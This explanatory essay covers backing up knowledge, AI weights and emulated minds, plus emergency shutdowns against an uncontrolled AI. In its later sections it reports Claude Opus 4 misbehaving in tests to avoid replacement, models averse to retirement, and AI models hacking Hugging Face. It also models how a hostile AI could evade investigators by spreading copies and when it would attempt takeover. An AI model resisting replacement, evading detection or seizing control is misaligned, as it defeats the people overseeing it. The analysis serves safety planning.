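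An archive can preserve a design more easily than the skill needed to manufacture it. Survivors could read how a steel furnace or a vaccine works and still ruin many batches before they succeeded. A stored AI model, if anyone could run it, might answer questions that the documents do not cover, but survivors would still need to practise. Keeping a manual skill in use preserves it more reliably. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main Shinto shrine roughly every twenty years since the seventh century, with interruptions, so each generation has learned the techniques from the one before.

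### Fogbank

The United States lost and recovered, within a few decades, the process for making a secret material code-named Fogbank, which is used in several of its nuclear warheads. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later dismantled the plant. The government needed Fogbank again when it decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

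Engineers built a new plant and tried to reproduce the old method, but the material did not meet the requirements. They eventually found that one of the ingredients used in the 1980s had contained an impurity essential to the final product, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better interviews with them before they retired could not have revealed this, though they would have helped with other parts of the process.

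The agency spent $69 million solving the production problems, a modest sum for a government, and the first refurbished warhead was about a year late. The engineers recovered the knowledge, but they had surviving records, old warheads, a chemical industry and time to experiment. A hundred survivors would have few of these, and they would face the same sort of problem with hundreds of ordinary materials at once.

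### Farming before industry

Hanson's argument about rebuilding would hold even if the archive were complete. A hundred survivors can practise at most a hundred trades, and most of them would have to spend their time producing food. They could not make a ball bearing or a light bulb, even with clear instructions. Hanson therefore expects them to hunt and gather at first if they have to, then farm, and return to industry only when there are enough people to support specialists.

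Small groups may even lose skills they start with. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The islanders, who numbered perhaps 4,000, stopped making bone tools and catching fish. Henrich proposed that difficult skills fade when there are too few experts to learn from. Other researchers think the Tasmanians found better uses for their time, so the case is suggestive at best.

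Books could still save much time. Survivors would know from the start that boiling water prevents disease, that clover restores soil and that a lens can light a fire. Few people knew all this the first time, so Hanson's estimate that retracing human history could take up to twenty thousand years looks too long for a group with a good library. Abandoned cities would also provide metal and glass for generations, but much of the easily extracted coal and oil is gone.

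Population growth sets a lower limit. French settlers in Quebec and their descendants, who had plenty of land and large families, roughly doubled every 25 to 30 years in the eighteenth century. At that rate, a hundred people would become a million in a little under four centuries. At 1% a year, still fast by the standards of most farming societies, it would take more than nine centuries.

The survivors would therefore need seeds in their first spring, but might have no use for most of GitHub's code for 400 to 1,000 years. By then the film would be near the lower end of its projected life, and perhaps nobody would remember where it was. Until then, people would have to preserve knowledge they could not yet apply. They could do this by teaching children to read and recopying the most useful books before the old ones fell apart, much as medieval scribes preserved Greek mathematics that few of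 their neighbours could follow.

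## Backups of digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It could be an AI system, if any have minds, or an emulation, which is a computer model of one person's brain detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. A refuge for digital minds would not need a farm, an air supply or a minimum breeding population. It would also avoid part of the problem of tacit knowledge, because a copy of a skilled mind would have the same skills.

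### What a stored mind needs

An AI model's abilities lie mostly in its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A computer can copy the weights exactly and check the copy digit by digit. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so nine would fit on one of the tapes that could have saved South Korea's lost files.

Restarting the model from tape would take about fifteen of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold its 2 terabytes of weights in working memory. Two standard eight-chip servers would supply that many and draw up to 20 kilowatts. Whoever restarts the model would also need software compatible with both the model and the chips, the key if the file is encrypted, and the skill to put all this together. If an AI system keeps notes on its past work or its users, those files are separate from the weights and need their own backup.

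After a lasting collapse, the chips that run a digital mind would probably be the weakest point, since only a few factories in the world can make them. A hundred survivors could not replace a burnt-out processor, even if they could copy out a farming manual by hand.

Old software can make a backup hard to restore even without a collapse. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* (2025) suggested restarting old models from time to time to satisfy any wish they have to continue. The computing cost would be negligible, but the cost of reinstalling all the old supporting software might not be. Regular restarts would also show whether the backup still worked.

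### Five sites and one shared flaw

Suppose an organisation keeps copies of a mind at five sites, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But the sites might share a flaw, such as a bug in the storage software, reliance on a single key that could be lost, or one administrator who can delete everything. If that flaw has a 0.1% chance of destroying every copy in any year, the annual risk of losing them all is at least 0.1%, however many sites share the flaw. The same limit applies to redundant pumps in the beta-factor model.

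| Period | All five sites lost separately, with yearly replacement | All five lost separately, with no replacement | Lost through the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 10 million | almost certain | 63% |

As long as someone replaces lost copies every year, almost all of the risk comes from the shared flaw. A sixth site would be a waste of money, while halving the chance of the flaw would nearly halve the risk over a century. If nobody replaces lost copies, the risk from separate losses grows to match the risk from the flaw after about a hundred years, so both need attention.

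Five backup sites owned by one company are all exposed to that company's bankruptcy, legal troubles and changes of policy. Spreading copies among independent owners, with different software and separate keys, would do more to help the mind survive than building more vaults under the same management.

### How long could copied minds preserve a society's values?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, consider what copying could do for whole institutions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would make it possible to keep almost any set of values in force for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The argument has three steps:

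1. **Storing the values.** Writing preserves them poorly. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an emulated founder or an AI that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant.
2. **Acting on them.** AI systems that share the values would do every job the institution depends on. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no time to change its views.
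3. **Surviving.** With copies all over the Earth, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the institution. Pandemics would not affect software, and nuclear power or stored fuel could keep computers running if dust blocked the sun.

The first step relies on error correction. If each of three copies of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote among them is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000. Codes more efficient than plain repetition can make errors extremely rare with a modest amount of extra storage. Error correction works for scattered hardware faults, but a meteor that hits the computer would damage every copy stored there, so the copies also have to be far apart.

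Finnveden and his co-authors consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI reliable goals. Even an AI that starts with the right goals has to keep learning about a changing world, and what it learns might alter its values. They suggest showing the evidence to several copies in different orders and comparing their conclusions. That would catch random drift, but it would be much less effective if an argument misled every copy in the same way, since copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. The paper's last resort is to stop AI systems from thinking about troublesome questions at all, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy and technology.

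The time spans are also demanding. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk of total loss below about one in 1.4 million, which is less than a thousandth of the risk from the shared flaw in the table. The paper cites an estimate that natural disasters have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation. At that rate, humans would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the claim requires AI institutions to be much hardier than people. That is plausible for asteroids and volcanoes. The paper is more tentative about hacking, which it suggests might cause worldwide damage in a society with very centralised power.

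They also assume that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. They claim only that such stability is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to create it.

### Why tyrannies would last as well as democracies

The three steps don't require the values to be good. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because other countries defeated it. Other dictatorships have ended when the leader died or when soldiers refused to obey. A world government run by loyal AI systems could not end in any of these ways, because it would have no foreign enemies, no mortal leader and no human soldiers.

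Automating soldiers and police may matter most to how long a dictatorship lasts. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people did not age. An immortal dictator would still need the army and police to cooperate, and automation would remove that need. Automation would also make surveillance cheap. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall far enough for a government to assign an AI watcher to every citizen.

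Carl Shulman, one of the three, makes the same point with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). They note that exact copying could produce minds committed to enforcing minority rights, the renunciation of war, or tyrannical rule.

Some stability is desirable, since basic rights give people little protection if the next government can abolish them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. But a government that nothing can remove may itself be a catastrophe, because it would permanently disempower the people under it. A seed vault does no harm however well it works, so governments should be much more cautious about backing up institutions than about backing up knowledge.

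### What AI companies have promised

Storing AI weights is routine, and Anthropic has promised to keep doing it for models it no longer offers. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) covers every model it has released publicly and every model it uses heavily internally from then on. The company also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models. Mowshowitz wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

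The reasons were partly practical. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will find retirement less alarming if it is reversible. The company also mentions users who are attached to a particular model, researchers who want to study old models and, most speculatively, the welfare of the models themselves.

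Anthropic's promise to preserve its models lasts at least as long as the company exists, which makes the company a single point of failure for all the copies. The promise does not specify the number or location of copies, and it does not oblige Anthropic to run the models again or act on their preferences. Storing a model's file is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

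Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying subscribers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company also gave Opus 3 a blog because the model had expressed an interest in sharing its reflections when interviewed. Anthropic did not promise the same for other models. In late November 2026, its *Model deprecations* listed six more that had retired between February and August and no longer answered requests. Anthropic repeated there that it hoped to make past models public again at some point.

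OpenAI has faced more public pressure. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, a model known for its warm manner, from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how the model's admirers reduced their demands. They first wanted the model back, then asked OpenAI to publish its weights. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI at least to promise not to delete the weights. OpenAI had not responded by 11 October, when a petition to keep GPT-4o available had 23,930 signatures and one to publish the weights had 472.

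Publishing weights is another way to preserve them. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has done this with two older models, Grok-1 and Grok-2.5. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no single bankruptcy or fire can destroy it, and nobody can withdraw it. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, acknowledges that developers lose control of weights after release, according to *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models*.

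### From fly brains to human brains

Nobody has uploaded a human mind. To do so, researchers would have to preserve or scan a brain in enough detail, work out what every cell and connection does, and run the result on a computer. They have made most progress on mapping:

| Brain or sample | Year of map | Neurons or cells | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
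| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | over 50 million |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 200,000 cells | about 523 million |

The mouse sample, from a project called MICrONS, covers about one five-hundredth of a mouse brain and produced 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) of data. At the same rate, a whole mouse brain would produce about 800 petabytes and a human brain nearly 2 million petabytes. The finished emulation could be far smaller than the images. If ten bytes were enough to describe each of 100 trillion connections, it would take up 1 petabyte and fit on 56 tapes.

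Ten bytes may not be enough, and a map of the brain does not by itself provide a working mind. Forty years after mapping the worm's 302 neurons, scientists still could not reproduce all its behaviour in a computer, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals alter it. Work on the fly has gone better in one respect, because in 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly map to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and trigger feeding. But predicting a reflex is still far from reproducing an individual fly, let alone its memories.

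Brain preservation would let people wait for better technology. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American advocacy group, awarded an $80,000 prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that its connections remained visible under an electron microscope. The method pumps a chemical fixative through the blood vessels, adds a form of antifreeze and stores the brain at about −135 °C. It is fatal, and nobody can reverse it. The foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that discoveries about how the brain stores memories have made preservation at the end of life a more viable choice.

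Neuroscientists are divided about whether preserving brains for later emulation would work. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 of them, and the median respondent gave roughly a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain keeps enough information for someone to emulate it. The median guess for the date of the first human emulation was about 2125. Faster progress in AI could bring that date forward, but for now no machine can read a preserved brain. The brain would need cooling until one could, so a long collapse would probably destroy it.

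### Is the restored copy the same person?

Bostrom and Shulman think an emulation could count as survival, much as waking from a coma does. They start from the view that the right computation produces consciousness whether it runs on neurons or silicon. The philosopher John Searle denied this, arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. If Searle was right, an upload might imitate a dead person perfectly without being conscious.

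Even if the copy is conscious, ordinary ideas of identity fit it badly. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who dies in a parachuting accident and returns a week later from a backup made five months before. Her friends might treat the loss as a kind of amnesia. The loss would be more serious with a backup from ten years earlier, and much more like an ordinary death with one from when she was five. Schwitzgebel suggests that death and personal identity may both be matters of degree.

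The case gets harder if Shriya committed a crime in July and is then restored from a backup made in March. If someone had started the March copy immediately, it would have lived a separate life and borne no blame for the crime. The restored Shriya differs from that copy only in starting later, so she could reasonably say that somebody else committed the crime. But if courts accepted this, criminals could escape punishment by restoring themselves from an earlier backup.

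Two copies of a mind cannot both be the same individual as the original, since they are two people, but each may remember the original's life and carry on its plans. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded that this continuity, rather than strict identity, is what matters in survival.

Whether a restored copy is the same person as the original matters less for recovery after a catastrophe, because a community that restarts a stored surgeon needs her skill, whoever she is. The question matters enormously to someone deciding whether to undergo a fatal scan, since the answer determines whether they would survive as the copy.

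### How much harm does deletion do?

If a recent backup exists, deleting a running mind seems much less bad than killing a human. With yearly backups, the victim loses six months on average. Schwitzgebel asks whether firefighters should therefore rescue two ordinary humans before two AI people who have backups. Most readers would probably say yes, but he notes that if irreplaceable humans always came first, AI people would never have fully equal rights. He also argues that secretly deleting a person's backup wrongs them even if they never need it, because it exposes them to a risk.

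A backup reduces the harm only if somebody will actually use it. Let r be the chance of restoration, g the time lost since the last save and V the life still ahead. The expected loss is then:

r × g + (1 − r) × V

If r is 90%, g is half a year and V is 50 years, the expected loss is 5.45 years, of which 5 come from the 10% chance that nobody restarts the copy.

Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, make a related objection to the retirement of AI models. They argue that a promise that makes restoration possible is no different in practice from permanent removal if nobody ever acts on it. They add that a model in use is part of many working relationships and communities, which will have moved on by the time anyone restarts it. The first objection is strong against a company that stores models indefinitely with no plan to run them. The second shows that people and perhaps models lose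 something during the gap, but interruption is still better than deletion if existing is good for the model.

It is also unclear what the models want. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training may equally have taught them to be calm about retirement, and it is hard to tell which explanation is right by asking them.

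### Who may restart or change a copy?

Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds protected from being copied against their will, which they list with imprisonment and murder as things that could happen unseen inside a computer. They propose something like child protection services for digital minds, with powers to inspect private machines. They also say that an AI able to give informed consent should not have to work without that consent.

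Requiring a mind's consent before copying it would not be enough to prevent abuse, because one unusually obliging mind could agree to unlimited copying and become a huge exploited workforce. The copies could also outnumber other voters in an election. To guard against harmful editing, Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind examine the results of a change and veto it, a use of backups that has no human equivalent. But the earlier self might veto changes that the later one had good reasons to want.

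Zack M. Davis, in *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, calls this approach too anthropomorphic. Davis argues that rights and consent make sense among creatures that evolution has given needs of their own, but that developers choose what an AI will want, and so what it will consent to. Davis imagines bots trained to campaign for a politician, which keep posting after the election is lost. In Davis's view, the mistake was to create minds that want something nobody else does, and treating the case as a question of free speech misses this. In the discussion below the comment, one of the two authors replied that analogies with humans probably work poorly here, but that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error.

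The criticism is convincing for newly designed AI systems but much less so for emulated people, who would already have human needs and might have left instructions. One of Schwitzgebel's readers asks what should happen if someone leaves a "Do Not Restore" order and the police want to revive her as a witness or put her on trial. After a catastrophe, a community short of doctors would be similarly tempted to revive a doctor who had left such an order.

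Bostrom and Shulman suggest archiving decommissioned AI systems instead of deleting them, so that a safer and richer society could later compensate them for restrictions or for work they did. Davis, on the other side of the debate, supports this but wonders whether an AI that took power would ever do the same for humans.

### Stealing a mind

A thief who copies a stored mind leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a conscious mind could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They also warn that war could become more profitable, because killing a human population destroys a country's economy, while an attacker who replaced a digital population could keep the computers and put other minds to work on them. Secrecy alone is no defence, since closed models can be breached too, as the open-weights letter quoted in Willison's *Open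 letters about AI development* (2026) points out.

Extra copies protect against loss but increase the risk of theft. If each of five sites has a 1% yearly chance of a successful break-in, the chance of at least one is 4.9% a year. Encrypting the copies helps, but if they all depend on a single key, losing it would make all five useless.

A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can protect a key against both loss and theft. It divides the key among, say, five people so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing about it. If each share has a 1% yearly chance of being lost and a 1% yearly chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the yearly chance of losing the key is about one in 100,000, and so is the chance of a thief obtaining it. The method also requires three people to agree before anyone restarts the mind. It cannot protect a mind while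 it is running, because the computer then has to hold the weights in usable form.

### The same protection for a hostile AI

Copying would protect an AI that worked against people as much as one that people valued. Suppose investigators have an independent 90% chance of finding each copy. They would find all the copies 59% of the time if there were five, but only 12% of the time if there were twenty. One missed copy could be enough to make more. This also complicates the case for archives, because a stored copy of a dangerous AI does nothing until somebody runs it, but it has to be guarded for as long as anybody could run it.

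The best time to act against the AI is before it has spread. After that, its remaining weakness is that every running copy needs computers and electricity, but hospitals, water pumps and food deliveries need them too.

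## Keeping people alive when networks or power must be switched off

Suppose an AI system that nobody controls is running on servers in several countries and doing serious harm. Governments could try to stop it by shutting down data centres, cutting networks or, at worst, turning off the electricity. But a long shutdown could kill many people, and leaders who knew this might hesitate until it was too late.

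### Two kinds of resilience

In a framework for such emergencies published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI. In an accident, many AI systems might interact faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. If an AI actively resists, he wants officials to approve increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they are sure the danger is over.

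| Class | What governments shut down | Likely harm from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of networks, autonomous robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Electricity and industrial production | Catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people |

The first kind of resilience in the framework keeps a loss of control reversible. Engineers would list the ways an AI could permanently escape human control and block them in advance. For example, robots' hardware would shut them down unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Large power systems would keep a physical shut-off that no cyberattack could bypass. Gruetzemacher argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligent AI if their defences rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around.

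The second kind makes the shutdown itself bearable, through stores of food and medicine and backup power. This could affect whether leaders order a shutdown at all. If they simply compare the expected harms, they should order one when:

p × w × H > C

Here p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, w is the chance that the shutdown works, H is the harm it would prevent and C is the harm it would cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would kill a billion people, a shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it, and the shutdown would kill 10 million. Leaders should order the shutdown if p is above 2%. If preparations cut the deaths from a shutdown to 1 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

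A leader who ordered a shutdown at a 0.2% chance that the threat was real would be responding to a false alarm 499 times out of 500. Making shutdowns less harmful therefore increases the need for reliable ways to check an alarm. Gruetzemacher leaves developing these to future work.

### Locks that depend on a few algorithms

The authorisation check for robots would rely on cryptography, and Gruetzemacher assumes for his examples that systems secure today would resist a superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker since 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say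 their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took this as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

Much of the internet has long relied on two families of public-key algorithms, RSA and elliptic curves. They help computers agree on a secret key over an open network and check that a software update comes from its maker. The security of each family depends on a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard to solve. If somebody finds an easy solution, every computer that uses the algorithm becomes vulnerable at once, so β is close to 1. The companies have not said whether the new weaknesses affect either family.

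Replacements are already available. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, after cryptographers spent years trying to break the candidates. The standards use different mathematics, and according to Anthropic the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), the two companies and six other large technology companies supported the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

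A replacement needs testing because it can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model in July, that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No working system depended on HAWK, so the discovery did no damage. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms.

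Several of the new standards rely on similar mathematics, so in 2025 NIST chose another algorithm, HQC, that relies on a different mathematical problem. Some connections already combine an old method with a new one, so an eavesdropper would have to break both. But changing algorithms can't protect messages already recorded. It is also slow for equipment with an algorithm built into its chips, which could include the robots in Gruetzemacher's example, whereas a hand-operated switch at a power station has no algorithm to replace.

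### Could anyone contain a superintelligence?

Gruetzemacher says few people have studied such emergencies because of an assumption that they would be unmanageable, and he cites the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can predict how. Similarly, an amateur playing a strong chess program can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a hostile AI to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. If so, w in the formula above would be close to zero, and no amount of stored food would make a shutdown worthwhile. They want governments to prevent anyone from building such an AI.

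Gruetzemacher's answer depends on closing nearly every route to a permanent takeover. He admits that experts would have to keep revising the list of routes and it is unclear which organisation could manage the work. Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument if the AI is far more capable than the people who write the list.

Their argument does not rule out containing weaker AI systems, which can also escape control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. Emergency plans are most useful against AI systems that are dangerous but that people can still defeat.

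### The CrowdStrike outage

Two recent accidents suggest what an emergency shutdown might involve. The first began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers around the world. The file required a comparison with a 21st piece of data, but the program on each computer supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st piece. When the program tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed.

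CrowdStrike corrected the file after 78 minutes. By then the fault had hit about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

Some computers recovered after a restart, but others crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them in person. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Most of the disrupted services were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

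Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe the recovery at ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. It had 8,647 crashes across roughly 14,500 devices, and staff had to fix 729 of the devices by hand. Clinical staff had a backup in their recently issued mobile phones, many of which still worked, so they could give patients medicines even when nearby computers were down. It also helped that the servers delivering patient records loaded a clean copy of their software at every restart. ECU Health was lucky that the update arrived just after midnight, when many of those servers were idle.

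CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a small group of computers first. This reduces β, because engineers can stop a faulty file before it reaches every machine.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, identifies several causes that together let the voltage rise too high. Many solar and wind plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, some conventional plants did less to control it than they should have, and operators had to switch on voltage-lowering equipment by hand.

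Within 20 seconds, three groups of power plants producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in southern and western Spain. The voltage rose further and more plants followed. An automatic defence system then cut off some customers to balance supply and demand. Like Ariane 5's backup rule, the system was designed for a different kind of failure, and it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Reducing the load on power lines can even raise the voltage.

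Spain's links to France and Morocco disconnected four seconds after the third group of plants did. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, this automatic separation kept the rest of Europe from losing power. The French link then helped Spain restart. Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, had power at its first substation by 12:43 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

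Most power stations need electricity to start, and some of the units meant to start without it have failed to. If governments shut down the whole European grid, no neighbouring country could supply that electricity, and restarting the grid would depend on those units.

Backup power worked unevenly. Portugal's mobile networks switched to batteries and generators, which ran down over the following hours. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, found that at the worst point 16% of customers of MEO, the best-prepared network, had no service, compared with more than 90% of DIGI's customers. Traffic at the four largest internet exchanges in Spain and Portugal fell by 33% to 70%, and *SPARC* (2026) notes that the disruption reached networks in Morocco and Angola.

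No Spanish ambulance service had a plan for a blackout, and at least one person died when a home ventilator lost power. Over three days, Spain had an estimated 147 more deaths than expected, although the uncertainty range includes zero.

Data centres mostly kept running on emergency power during the blackout. But when some generators failed at one large data centre, global internet routing suffered more than it had from the blackout itself, according to emergenCITY, a German research centre. If people tried to stop an AI by cutting off the public electricity supply, homes would lose power immediately, while the AI's computers could keep running until their backup fuel ran out. Shutting down the data centres directly would do much less harm.

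### Food, water and medicine without industry

Neither accident lasted long enough to cause a famine. A shutdown to contain an AI might last for months, because restoring power and networks before engineers had removed the AI could let it start again.

Water would be the first problem, since most cities need electric pumps to supply it. The Sphere standards for disaster relief call for at least 15 litres per person per day and no more than 500 people per hand pump. A city of a million would need about 2,000 hand pumps, assuming it had usable groundwater. Disinfecting the water would take only about 30 kilograms of chlorine a day at 2 milligrams per litre, a common dose for clear water. The city could store a year's supply, but it would have to replace chlorine products that lose strength with age. Without pumps, sewage would also become a danger, so people would need latrines far from the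 wells.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall after a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fuel, fertiliser and pesticides, yields would fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once those stocks ran out, yields would be 35% to 48% below normal. Some regions could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer industrial supplies.

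Nobody would have to starve because of these losses if people ate most of the crops themselves. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people eat only 55% of the calories in the world's crops directly. Another 36% goes to animals, which return about 4% as meat, milk and eggs, and the rest goes to biofuel and other uses. People therefore receive about 59% of the calories farmers grow. If the losses for the four crops applied to all crops, farmers would still produce 52% to 65% of today's calories, about as much as people eat now.

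But the food would often be far from the people who needed it. Trucks and trains would have little fuel, farmers would have to do much of the harvesting by hand, and working animals would need some of the grain. Large cities far from farmland would be in the most danger. Governments could prepare by storing grain near those cities, reserving fuel for food transport, stocking hand tools and seed, and planning how to move people closer to food.

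Some of the foods that researchers recommend for a nuclear winter would not help if the power were switched off. Factories can make protein without sunlight by feeding natural gas to microbes, but this takes a lot of equipment and electricity. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) estimates that feeding one person this way takes about 6% of the electricity that the United States produces per person, or roughly 90 watts around the clock. A working grid could easily supply that, but a village without one probably could not. The sun would still shine after a shutdown, so ordinary farming would be the better option.

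Medicine is harder to replace, though some treatments need almost no technology. A solution of sugar, salt and clean water saves most people with severe diarrhoea, which would be a common danger if water supplies failed. But people who depend on ventilators or dialysis could die within hours or days of losing power, and many drugs come from a few specialised factories.

When insulin ran short in Japanese-occupied Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a refugee with diabetes, and her husband Victor learned from a medical textbook how to extract it from the pancreases of water buffalo. They are credited with keeping more than 200 people alive. But hundreds of millions of people now have diabetes, and millions of them would die without insulin, many more than improvised production could supply. It would be far more effective to give insulin factories, waterworks and hospitals their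 own power supplies, with controls that do not need the internet, so that they could keep running during a shutdown.

### Is resilience politically easier than slowing AI?

Gruetzemacher claims that governments could adopt resilience measures more easily than they could slow AI development. This is plausible for measures that also help in storms and ordinary blackouts, because people can support them without agreeing about AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an August letter in which more than 100 companies, including competing AI developers, urged organisations to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

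But signing a letter costs much less than paying for the work. Gruetzemacher himself writes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a catastrophe. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E (2026) recommended fixes that used technology already available, but many of them had not been in place when the voltage rose.

Other parts of his plan could be as contentious as slowing AI. He concedes that preparing for the more drastic shutdowns would be politically difficult, and that many safeguards would have limited effect unless adopted worldwide. A rule that robots must stop when they lack human approval would have to bind manufacturers everywhere, including in rival countries. Public opinion can change after an accident. The Hugging Face incident was one of several that led some political and technology leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI.

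### Would it deter a hostile AI?

Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to discourage an AI from attempting a takeover, because it would make success less certain and the threat of a shutdown more believable. This could only work on a system that plans and weighs risks, so it would not prevent accidents. For such a system, let G be the value it places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and S the value of staying under human control. If it maximises expected value, it will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above:

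q = (S − F) / (G − F)

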